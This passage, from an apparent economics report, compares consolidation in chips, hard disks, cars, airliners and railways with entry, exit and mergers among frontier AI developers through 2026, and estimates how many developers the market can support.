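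One likely reason is that much of the market didn't need the newest chips. Foundry work at 16 to 65 nanometres brought in $35 billion in 2020, 46 percent of foundry revenue, so the leading-edge firms were competing for much less than the whole market. Older products also kept companies in business after they stopped pursuing the newest chips. GlobalFoundries and the Taiwanese company UMC both stopped work on 7 nanometres in 2018 because costs kept rising and the return looked doubtful, but both still make chips. GlobalFoundries has $1.575 billion in American subsidies and a $3.1 billion defence contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*. Other companies closed their fabs and paid TSMC to make their designs, which gave TSMC the volume to pay for its next fab.

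The number of leading-edge chipmakers could easily have fallen to two. Intel shipped its 10-nanometre chips in 2019, more than two years late, and lost its technical lead to TSMC and Samsung. But its chip revenue, the largest in the world, sustained it while it caught up. Chip designers wanted a third supplier, and the American industry association was urging its government to fund fabs outside Taiwan, where TSMC then made 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* still counts three companies at the advanced end. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*, Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. The lead has thus kept changing among the three, although the performance differences between their chips of the same named generation are now fairly small.

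### Memory chips and hard disks

The surviving makers of memory chips sell nearly identical products, so a glut pushes prices below the cost of all but the most efficient factories. In early 2020, Samsung had 44 percent of the market for DRAM, a computer's working memory, SK Hynix had 29 percent and Micron had 21 percent, which gives an effective number of firms of about 3.1. The number of DRAM makers at the peak is less certain, but some of the exits are well known. Intel, which pioneered DRAM, stopped making it in 1985 under pressure from Japanese competitors. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and was taken over by Micron.

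Consolidation among hard disk drive makers is better documented. Igami and Uetake (2016), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, followed the industry month by month from 1996 to 2015, when about a dozen makers shrank to three. Their data contain six mergers, five exits and one entry. During the shakeout of the 1980s and early 1990s, small companies had mostly gone into liquidation.

Disk makers could do little to set themselves apart, because drives of the same capacity were interchangeable and most computer buyers didn't know which brand they owned. Storage density doubled about every 12 months, which made production equipment obsolete within a few quarters, so a company had to keep paying for new equipment to stay in the market, much as an AI developer has to keep training new models.

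A bankrupt disk maker's old equipment was worth little, but its engineers knew things nobody had written down, so rivals bought whole companies to get the teams. Buying a company also removed a competitor. Reggie Murray, who founded the disk maker Ministor, told Igami and Uetake that "it's cheaper to buy them than to compete with them". *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) studies the last step, from five firms to three. This happened in 2011 and 2012, when Seagate bought Samsung's disk business and Western Digital bought Hitachi's.

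Merger control probably helped to stop consolidation at three firms. The published version of the study, *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020), describes a rule of thumb under which authorities block mergers once an industry is down to three firms. Computer makers also had a reason to avoid a monopoly, since they routinely kept a second supplier in case the first ran short.

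Igami and Uetake's 2016 draft also estimates how the number of firms affects innovation. In their model, the incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms grows from one to three, then rises slowly for the most productive firms and can fall for the weakest. Blocking mergers once five firms remained gave slightly better results for society than waiting until three remained, while allowing a duopoly or monopoly did far more harm. These results come from simulations of one industry already in decline, so they are only a loose guide to others.

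### American cars and Klepper's model

Demand for disks was shrinking by the end, but an industry can also lose most of its firms while sales boom. The economist Steven Klepper counted about 270 American car makers at the peak in 1909 and nine in 1941. Annual production rose from about 124,000 cars in 1909 to about 4.5 million in 1929.

Klepper's 1996 explanation begins with the fact that a cheaper way of making cars is worth more to a company that makes more of them. An invention that saves $5 a car is worth $500,000 a year to a firm making 100,000 cars a year and $5,000 to a firm making 1,000, though it may cost both firms the same to develop.

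In a simplified version of the model, a firm makes q cars at a price p and spends r on research. Research lowers its cost per car from c to c − a√r, where a measures the firm's skill at research. Its profit, before the cost of expanding, is

q(p − c + a√r) − r

The firm earns most by spending r = (aq/2)², which lowers the cost of each car by a²q/2. With a at 0.02, a firm making 100,000 cars spends $1 million and saves $20 a car. A firm making 10,000 cars spends $10,000 and saves $2 a car. After paying for the research, the large firm is $10 a car better off and the small one $1. The shakeout then follows in these steps:

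1. Firms enter at different times and with different skill at research. Each starts small, because expanding quickly is expensive.
2. Early entrants have had longer to grow, so they do more research and earn more on each car.
3. Those higher margins make further growth worthwhile, and the early entrants pull further ahead in size.
4. As the large firms expand, the price falls. After a while even a skilled newcomer can't cover its costs at the size at which it would have to start, and entry stops.
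5. The price keeps falling. The smallest and least skilled firms leave first, and most of them are late entrants.

In this model, rivals can copy last year's improvements for free, but a shakeout still happens because firms that are already large have more reason to pay for the next improvement.

The main prediction is that early entrants should outlive late ones, even decades later. The surviving car makers fit this prediction. Ford, Buick, Cadillac and Oldsmobile had all started by 1903, and the last three became divisions of General Motors. Chrysler dates from 1925 but grew out of Maxwell, which began in 1904. In Klepper's statistics on the whole industry, early entrants also had lower exit rates than late ones. Exit rates were also lower for companies with experience in carriages, bicycles or engines and for companies founded by former employees of leading car makers.

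Other economists have explained shakeouts by a single change in technology. AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms* describes a study in which Klepper and Kenneth Simons compared Klepper's account with two such rivals in cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. In one rival account, firms that fail to master a major invention leave the industry. In the other, the industry settles on a standard design, and firms then compete to make it cheaply. Klepper and Simons concluded that the growing dominance of early entrants explained the shakeouts better than either rival account.

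Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald explain the shakeout in tires differently in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*. They attribute the wave of exits in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916, and find that the number of cars sold doesn't explain it. If they are right, a shakeout ends once the survivors have all adopted the new method. In Klepper's model, it continues for as long as research is more profitable for large firms than for small ones. The long survival advantage of early entrants favours Klepper's model, though an invention could still have determined when most of the tire makers left.

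The American car industry continued to consolidate after 1941. Studebaker stopped making cars in 1966, and Chrysler bought American Motors in 1987. By then Japanese and European companies were selling large numbers of cars in the United States, so American buyers could choose from more than just the remaining domestic makers.

### Airliners and state support

Four Western companies sold wide-body passenger jets in the late 1970s: Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and Airbus. Developing one cost billions of dollars before the first delivery, and there were too few orders to repay all four companies. Lockheed decided in 1981 to end production of its only wide-body, the TriStar, after losing about $2.5 billion on it. Boeing acquired McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and since then Boeing and Airbus have made nearly all large Western airliners.

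Airbus would probably not have lasted without government support. It began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German manufacturers, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Their governments lent it much of the fixed cost of developing each new aircraft, to be repaid out of sales. If an aircraft sold badly, taxpayers took the loss, so Airbus had less of its own money at risk. Its first aircraft entered service in 1974, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003, a wait that few private investors would have accepted.

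The World Trade Organization later found that some of the government loans to Airbus were illegal subsidies, and that Boeing had also received illegal aid. State support ensured that Boeing's remaining rival would be European, but it may not have increased the number of manufacturers. Airbus took orders that Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas needed, and without Airbus, McDonnell Douglas might have survived as the second firm.

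Government money has bought much less in chipmaking. Khan and Flynn estimate that subsidies to SMIC, China's largest foundry, came to more than 40 percent of its revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with 1 to 3 percent at Intel, TSMC and Samsung. SMIC still reached 7 nanometres about five years after TSMC, in time for a Huawei phone in 2023. Part of the difference is scale, since China's national chip subsidies up to 2018 totalled $18.8 billion while TSMC alone was investing $34 billion in new fabs. SMIC also had to work without ASML's best machines because the Dutch government stopped their export to China, whereas Airbus could buy engines and parts from the same American suppliers as Boeing.

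### Railways and Wheeler's warning

American railways consolidated through debt. Companies borrowed heavily to build lines ahead of demand, and more than 100 went bankrupt when Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Further crashes followed in the early 1880s and the 1890s. An interview by the journalist Derek Thompson traces most busts of that era to the railways.

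The bankrupt companies' lines stayed open because track is worth almost nothing anywhere else. New owners took over the companies and combined them. J.P. Morgan's syndicate, for example, turned several into the Southern Railway. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Antitrust law slowed the process. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up a holding company that had joined the Great Northern and Northern Pacific railways. But mergers continued. Regulators approved one between Canadian Pacific and Kansas City Southern in 2023, and Rao (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, discusses a proposal to combine Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern.

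Electricity and telecommunications went through similar collapses. Samuel Insull's utility empire failed in 1932, costing investors more than $2 billion, and regional monopolies followed. After the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2003, Level 3 bought the networks of several bankrupt competitors and Verizon took over what remained of WorldCom. A handful of large carriers then owned most of the broadband network.

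Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the American telecoms regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railways could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. On this view, companies that depend on new investment fail first, and companies with profits from other businesses can buy what is left at a low price.

American bankruptcy law makes buying a failed AI developer easier, because a company in bankruptcy can usually drop contracts that neither side has finished carrying out. A buyer could therefore acquire the developer's models, staff and customers without taking on hundreds of billions of dollars in promised compute payments.

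Kshirsagar argues that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, so newcomers can't build a competitor from a bankrupt company's old hardware, as they could with railway lines or fibre. That leaves Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which can keep buying new chips out of their own cash flow. The estimate of one to three years may be too short, since customers were still renting Nvidia's H100 in 2026, four years after it began shipping. But rental prices held up during a chip shortage, so they are weak evidence of what old chips would be worth after a crash.

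In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects other buyers to gain. He compares a possible crash to the fibre bust and thinks utilities and infrastructure funds could buy cheap assets to power the next phase of growth. Infrastructure funds could buy the buildings and power connections while the large technology companies buy the laboratories. Cheap data centres would then lower costs for the surviving developers, including any independent ones.

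Wheeler's conclusion assumes that regulators allow mergers. The authorities let disk makers merge until only three remained, but railway groups stopped combining when the courts intervened. Regulators have a harder choice in a crash, because a failing company may close if they block its sale.

### Industries that kept more firms

Klepper's lecture slides, *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, describe cars, tires, penicillin and televisions as extreme cases and lasers as the "exception that proves the rule". Laser makers spend heavily on research, yet the number of American producers kept rising for about thirty years. Lasers for eye surgery and for cutting steel used different technologies, so research on one did little to improve the other. A company could lead in one small market without being large overall. In a later study, Klepper and Ajay Bhaskarabhatla found that a shakeout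 began in the 1990s, once a new kind of solid-state laser could serve many of these markets.

The world car industry has resisted consolidation for longer, despite much higher fixed costs. In December 2008 Sergio Marchionne, then head of Fiat, predicted that within about two years only six mass-market car makers would remain. He thought a company needed to make at least 5.5 million cars a year to survive. More than a dozen large car makers still compete, and several make far fewer cars than that. In 2024 BMW sold about 2.5 million cars and Tesla about 1.8 million, and both made billions of dollars in profit.

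Marchionne was estimating minimum efficient scale, and his estimate failed for several reasons. Car buyers want different things, and some will pay extra for a particular brand. Manufacturers buy many parts from the same suppliers, which spreads much of the development cost across the industry. Governments rescued failing companies, including General Motors and Chrysler in 2009. Electric motors let newcomers such as Tesla and BYD compete without a century of experience with engines.

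### End states and speed

The table puts the cases together. The halving time assumes a constant rate of decline between the two counts.

| Industry | Firms before | Firms after | Halving time | Main reason for exits | What slowed or stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge processors and other logic chips | 18 or more (2001) | 3 (2020) | 7 years | Fab costs outgrew sales | Intel's large revenue; demand for alternatives to TSMC |
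| DRAM memory | no firm count | 3 with 94% of sales (2020) | unknown | Price slumps, interchangeable products | Survivors large enough to fund new fabs |
| Hard disk drives | about 12 (1996) | 3 (2015) | 10 years | Mergers, constant re-equipping | Merger control; buyers wanting a second supplier |
| American cars | about 270 (1909) | 9 (1941) | 6–7 years | Research paid large firms better | Continued slowly; imports added rivals |
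| Western wide-body jets | 4 (1974) | 2 (1997) | 23 years | Too few orders to repay development | European government loans |
| American railways | more than 100 failed after 1873 | 7 groups with two-thirds of track (early 1900s) | unknown | Debt and financial crashes | Antitrust law |
| American lasers | growing for about 30 years | shakeout from the 1990s | none at first | One technology came to serve many uses | Separate markets until then |
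| Cars worldwide | forecast of 6 (2008) | more than 12 (2026) | none | Forecast exits did not happen | Varied tastes, shared suppliers, rescues |

Capital-intensive industries usually end up with two or three leading firms, often alongside a group of followers that sell older or more specialised products. Where there were many leading firms at first, their number typically halved every six to ten years. Aircraft makers took longer to consolidate, but there were only four of them, and each aircraft model stays in production for decades.

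### How far the comparison holds for AI

Most of the cases in the table are famous because so few firms survived, and Klepper chose his four for the same reason. A 1982 survey of 46 new products by Michael Gort and Klepper found that shakeouts were common but that most were much milder than the one in cars. The fall in the number of firms in a randomly chosen industry is therefore likely to be smaller than the table suggests. But AI shares the main features of the severe cases, heavy research spending and fast product cycles, so the average across all industries would probably underestimate its shakeout.

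The counts also use different standards for how far behind a leading firm can be. Intel was still counted as one of three leading-edge chipmakers when it was more than two years late. By that standard, AI has at least ten leading firms instead of three, and its shakeout has barely begun. But an AI model is out of date within months, while a chip generation lasts for years, so a three-month lag in AI is closer to a one-generation lag in chips. By that measure, AI is already down to the number of leading firms that these industries usually end up with.

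Imitation is much cheaper in AI than in chipmaking. SMIC spent billions of dollars and hired perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry, and it still trailed by five years, while Moonshot trails the AI leaders by only a few months. Cheap imitation is central to Goldstein and Salib's case against natural monopoly, but it doesn't rule out a shakeout among the leaders. In Klepper's model, copying is free after a year, but most firms still disappear because only large firms can pay for the next round of research.

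Two other parts of Klepper's model fit AI less well. The model predicts that late entrants fail first because they can't grow quickly, but an AI developer can rent computing power and reach customers over the internet. Anthropic started six years after OpenAI and had overtaken it in revenue by the summer of 2026, though its founders came from OpenAI, which fits Klepper's finding about the former employees of leading firms. Klepper's model also assumes that research mainly cuts costs for a product everyone wants. If different developers excelled at different work, AI could develop like the laser industry. tmychow sees little sign of this. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, the median model to reach the top five stayed there for only three weeks. Users who switch that fast treat the models as substitutes. General-purpose models also resemble the solid-state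 laser, which ended the separate markets for lasers.

Demand for AI is growing much faster than demand for chips did. Chipmakers dropped out because fab costs grew faster than sales, whereas the leading AI developers' revenue has so far mostly grown faster than their costs. While that continues, AI lacks the main cause of the chip industry's consolidation. But AI could still consolidate even if demand keeps growing, since most American car manufacturers disappeared while car sales grew 36-fold.

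Several AI developers also have rich parent companies that can cover their losses for years. tmychow doubted that even this would be enough. He projected that a leading training run in 2028 would need a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion, and noted that the lower figure would use up Microsoft's cash reserves and a year of its free cash flow. His estimate now looks too pessimistic, since Microsoft planned about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, and most of the Claude models released that year cost a small fraction of the $19 billion he expected for a single run.

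But a parent company that can afford a division's losses may still leave the business. IBM, Fujitsu, Samsung and Hitachi all had other businesses that could have paid for their hard disk divisions, but each sold its division to a competitor between 2002 and 2012. Lockheed could have used its defence profits to keep building airliners, but chose to stop. In both industries, the parent left when it no longer needed the product for its main business. Google has search and cloud services to defend, so it has more reason to stay in AI than Hitachi had to stay in disks. The same may be true of Meta and Amazon, but either could buy models from another company, just as many chip companies closed their fabs and became customers of TSMC.

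## Entry, exit and merger among AI developers since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, then led for about a year. Several companies have caught up since. No developer that reached the frontier has closed, but several have fallen behind, and one of them, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX.

### From one leader to sixteen developers past GPT-4

In September 2023, the first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper described a market with one clear leader. By November 2024 they counted 16 laboratories whose models had passed the original GPT-4. The count uses the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. If one model's score is Δ points higher than another's, it should win a share of comparisons equal to

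1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model then had 1,340 points and Anthropic's, in fourth place, had 1,286, so OpenAI's model would beat Anthropic's about 58 percent of the time. It would beat the original GPT-4, which had 1,186 points, 71 percent of the time.

GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, so a laboratory could be a year and a half behind the frontier and still be one of the 16 that had passed it. The top four on the leaderboard (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, in that order) are a closer approximation of the number of frontier developers. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter.

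According to Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since GPT-4 came out. Excluding the year GPT-4 held the record, the lead has changed hands roughly once every three months.

### Entries, exits and changes of ownership

The table lists the main events that changed, or could have changed, the number of developers.

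| Date | Event | Effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Elon Musk founds xAI | One more |
| April 2023 | Google merges its Brain and DeepMind laboratories | None, since both had the same parent |
| March 2024 | Microsoft hires most of Inflection's staff | One fewer |
| June 2024 | Amazon hires Adept's leaders and much of its team | One fewer |
| August 2024 | Google hires Character.AI's founders | One fewer |
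| January 2026 | David Silver leaves Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence | A possible entrant |
| January 2026 | MiniMax and Z.ai list in Hong Kong | None |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | None |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre | None |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists, raising $75 billion | None |
| June 2026 | Reflection AI rents computing power from SpaceX | A possible entrant |
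| August 2026 | Jeff Dean and colleagues leave Google to found Discovery Loop | A possible entrant |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists, raising $81.3 billion | None |
| December 2026 | SpaceX and Tesla end merger talks | None |

The 2024 deals were effectively acquisitions. Inflection was among the first companies to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI lists its Inflection-2 alongside GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Four months after Inflection announced that model, Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license the models. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all continued as companies but stopped competing to build leading models. The buyers got the teams, as disk makers had wanted to do when they bought their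 rivals. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger but allowed it.

Outright closures are harder to find. The nearest case among the laboratories that Korinek and Vipra name is China's 01.AI, which ranked close behind the top four in November 2024. A few months later it stopped training the largest models and began building business products on other developers' models. It left frontier development but stayed in business, much as the chipmaker GlobalFoundries did when it stopped developing the most advanced chips.

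### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, valuing xAI at $250 billion and itself at $1 trillion, according to *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, with much of that revenue coming from Musk's other businesses. Asplund (2026), in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, estimates that xAI and the social network X, which xAI had already bought, were together earning about $3.8 billion a year at the end of 2025.

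It is hard to say whether xAI would have failed on its own. It had raised $20 billion a month before the sale, so it was not about to run out of money. But a year of frontier development costs $25 billion at the middle estimate, so xAI would soon have needed more.

In May, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic needed the capacity because demand had far exceeded its plans. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX could spare the site because it had struggled to connect it to its other data centres, due to delays between them and mismatched chips. This suggests xAI's weakness was partly technical, since it had more chips than it could use well.

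xAI remained in the industry after the lease. Its next model, Grok 5, was in training at Colossus II, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. But the rental business has grown much larger than xAI's own sales. By November, Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost (2026). Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December. That is nearly ten times what xAI and X earned at the end of 2025. After an initial fixed period, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could now close its AI laboratory and still have a large AI business, so having a rich parent does not guarantee that xAI will keep training models.

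Many investors expected SpaceX to merge with Tesla next. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* that the two companies ended their talks on 7 December because they could not agree on a price. Berkowitz adds that the announcement could be a negotiating move, since Musk controls both companies. A merger would give xAI a bigger parent company but would not change the number of frontier developers.

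### Developers that dropped back

AI developers have fallen behind much more often than they have closed or been bought. Lags for 2024 and 2025 can be calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates for older models, in the same way as for the summer of 2026.

| Developer | Earlier model | Lag at release | Model in 2026 | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 34 days | Grok 4.6 | 188 days |
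| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days | Muse Spark 1.2 | 181 days |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 105 days | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 189 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) | 135 days | Qwen 3.8 Max | 150 days |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (November 2024 version) | 151 days | Mistral Medium 3.5 | about 16 months |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 303 days | Kimi K3 | 133 days |

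By these figures, Meta and xAI each had a model within three months of the best and then lost that position. Meta held it only briefly, because Llama 3.1 was already ten weeks behind when it came out. xAI's 34-day lag is the least certain figure because it is measured from the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the March version was already as good as Grok 4, xAI's lag was 106 days, just outside the three-month limit.

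Moonshot moved the other way, from ten months behind to a little over four, and its next model was closer still. A follower can also take the lead. In October 2025, Anthropic's best score on the index was one that OpenAI had passed six months earlier, but a year later Anthropic held the record. The index may underrate Anthropic's models, whose strengths differ from those of most others, but correcting for that probably would not remove the whole six-month lag.

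A rich parent company makes it easier for a developer to recover after falling behind. Google returned to the frontier at the end of September 2026, less than two months after Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis was handing over leadership of Google DeepMind and that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving. Meta can afford to stay behind for longer. Korinek and Vipra point out that it earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving its Llama models away, and that a latecomer with a weaker model had few other ways to matter. Amazon is in a similar position with Ergo. An independent developer that fell six months behind would have to persuade investors that it could catch up.

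### New entrants

Experienced researchers are still starting companies. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported the founding of Ineffable Intelligence in January. Dean's company, Discovery Loop, has an unusually strong group of founders, including Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who all worked with Dean at Google. According to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*, Google has invested in the company from the start and has agreed to provide its computing power for at least a year. Discovery Loop would count as independent as long as Google doesn't control it, but Google is its main supplier for now and also a potential competitor.

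Reflection AI is a well-funded entrant, but it still spends far less than frontier developers. It will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). This is $1.8 billion a year, about a quarter of even the low estimate of what a frontier developer spends on R&D compute. If this is most of Reflection's budget, it cannot match the leaders' research at 2026 prices, though it can hope to become a good follower or to reach the frontier through a much cheaper method.

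Korinek and Vipra's remark about xAI therefore needs updating. In 2024, anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier, but the amount required has since grown to tens of billions of dollars a year.

### How many stayed at the frontier for two years

The working definition of a frontier developer allows a lag of at most three months. The latest count was on 3 December. Applying the definition on that date each year gives two groups of developers that can be followed for two years.

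In December 2023, only OpenAI qualified as a frontier developer. GPT-4 had scored 122 on the index in March, and Anthropic, whose Claude 2 scored 119.9, was nearly nine months behind. OpenAI was still at the frontier two years later. No rival in Epoch AI's table had matched GPT-5's score of 150 by mid-October 2025, so OpenAI was at most about seven weeks behind on 3 December 2025.

In December 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic qualified as frontier developers. OpenAI had moved ahead on 12 September with o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, and Google's and Anthropic's best models were both 82 days behind. All three companies were also at the frontier on 3 December 2026.

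xAI is a borderline case in the 2024 group. The version of Grok-2 that it released on 12 December 2024 scored 130.3, barely above the 130.0 that Anthropic had reached in June. If the version on sale nine days earlier was even slightly weaker, xAI was 166 days behind. On the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used, however, it ranked above Anthropic. Including xAI would make the result three out of four.

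A developer "stayed" if it was at the frontier on both dates, even if it dropped out in between, as Anthropic and Google did. The result also depends on the day chosen. By 31 December 2024, OpenAI's September models were 110 days old and no rival had matched them on the index, so OpenAI was the only frontier developer. With a six-month limit, five developers qualified on that day: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Two years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still well within that limit, while xAI's and DeepSeek's summer releases missed it by about a week. Under this looser definition, between three and five of the five survived, depending on how the two near misses are counted.

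The choice of tests can change the result even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that DeepSeek V3 was 105 days behind on Epoch AI's index when it came out, but 9.8 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index. By mid-2026 the same comparison put the best open-weight models 2 to 3.5 months behind, so a few of their developers might have counted as frontier developers. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, and on the private tests none of these developers would come close to counting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release the weights of most of their models, so the disagreement between tests mainly affects which other developers belong in each group.

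### What so few years can show

The survival of all three developers over two years is weak evidence of stability, because it would be more likely than not even if AI were consolidating as fast as leading-edge chipmaking did. The number of leading-edge chipmakers halved about every seven years, so each had roughly an 82 percent chance of lasting any two years. If AI developers had the same chance, and their fates were independent, all three would last two years 55 percent of the time.

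Much faster consolidation is also possible. If each developer had only a 37 percent chance of staying for two years, all three would still stay about one time in twenty. At that rate, the number of frontier developers would halve in less than 17 months. The same record also fits an industry that never loses a leading firm, and two years of data are too little to tell which is right.

The number of frontier developers rose from one to three in 2024, and xAI and Moonshot have since come close to the frontier or briefly reached it. This rules out the strong version of the natural monopoly argument, in which the first company's lead keeps growing from the start. It is weaker evidence about whether a shakeout will come later, because the number of American car makers also rose for years before most of them disappeared.

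### How easy funding may have delayed exits

The free-entry models assume that firms cover their costs from sales, but AI developers have relied heavily on investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If frontier development costs $25 billion a year, Anthropic's proceeds would pay for more than three years of it without any sales.

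If fixed costs kept rising and tripled to $75 billion a year in 2027, the same proceeds would last only 13 months. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and Parekh (2026) expects it to in 2027. A weak stock market that year would be a better test of how many developers can survive than anything that has happened since 2022.

Investors have also supported companies far from the frontier. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and a year later investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had not released a product. The chip equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai each raised well under $1 billion from their listings, which is enough to sustain a follower but would fund less than two weeks of frontier development at the middle estimate.

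Some of this money comes from suppliers. Google invests in Discovery Loop and supplies its computing power. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, which is paying SpaceX to use Nvidia's chips. Suppliers have a reason to keep their customers in business while demand is growing, so weak developers can last longer than their own sales would allow. But if demand for chips fell, suppliers would have less money to invest just when developers needed it most. Several developers could then exit within a year or two of each other, even after a long period with almost no exits.

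## Estimates for the next ten years

At 2026 costs and revenue, the AI market can support roughly two to four frontier developers. The free-entry formula, Sutton's theory and the history of other industries all give numbers in or near that range, and there were three such developers at the start of December. Only minimum efficient scale gives a very different number. Whether the number of developers rises or falls by 2036 depends mainly on whether research budgets grow as fast as revenue.

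### Free entry

The formula N = √(S/F) uses S, the amount customers spend in a year, and F, the amount one developer must spend on research in a year. The estimates of F are $10 billion, $25 billion and $40 billion. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, $105 billion in August 2026, is too low for S because it leaves out Google. Exponential View's estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year (cited by You and Bye) is too high because it includes companies that don't train leading models.

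| Yearly fixed cost | N if S = $105 billion | N if S = $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| $25 billion | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| $40 billion | 1.6 | 2.2 |

At the middle estimate of research costs, the market can support two developers that cover their costs, but not quite a third developer. With S at $200 billion, three equal developers would each earn about $22 billion before paying for research, which is $3 billion less than the research costs.

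Anthropic's margin provides a rough check on the formula. Under quantity competition, a firm's margin, the share of revenue it keeps after serving its customers, equals its market share. Anthropic's market share is 62 percent if the market is $105 billion and 33 percent if it is $200 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 30 percent of its revenue on inference and about 18 percent on sales, administration and cloud partners. That left a margin of 52 percent, which is between the two predictions.

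A growing market can support more developers only if revenue rises faster than the cost of research, F. If F stays at 10 percent of the industry's revenue, the number of developers, N, is √(1/0.10), or about three, whether customers spend $200 billion or $20 trillion. At 4 percent, N is five. The middle estimate of F, $25 billion, is 12.5 percent of a $200 billion market.

Future revenue growth is very uncertain, but company valuations indicate how much revenue investors need. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the revenue at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's future cash flows would justify their spring 2026 funding-round valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If investors require a return of 15 percent a year and the companies eventually keep 25 percent of revenue as cash, the two would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion a year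 after ten years. With a 10 percent return and a 40 percent cash margin, they would need $733 billion. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic alone would need $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030.

| Revenue in 2036 | N if F stays at $25 billion | N if F is 10% of revenue | N if F is 4% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $733 billion | 5.4 | 3.2 | 5 |
| $2,790 billion | 10.6 | 3.2 | 5 |

The cash margins in Peterson's calculation also limit how many developers there can be. With two equal firms, quantity competition leaves each with 50 percent of its revenue after serving customers. If 25 percent must remain as cash, 25 percent is left for research. With three equal firms, each has 33 percent after serving customers, which leaves only 8 percent for research. Anthropic spends about 37 percent of its revenue on research today. A 40 percent cash margin is impossible with three equal firms.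 Investors who paid these prices were therefore betting on about two strong developers, on customers who rarely switch, or on income from sources other than selling access to models.

### When more research brings more revenue

Sutton's formula doesn't need S or F. It depends on how much more customers will pay for the model that a bigger research budget produces. Suppose their willingness to pay rises as research compute to the power α. Raising quality by 1 percent then takes about 1/α percent more compute, so γ in the earlier formula equals 1/α, and

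N + 1/N − 2 = 1/(2α)

| α | Extra willingness to pay from doubling compute | N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.0 |
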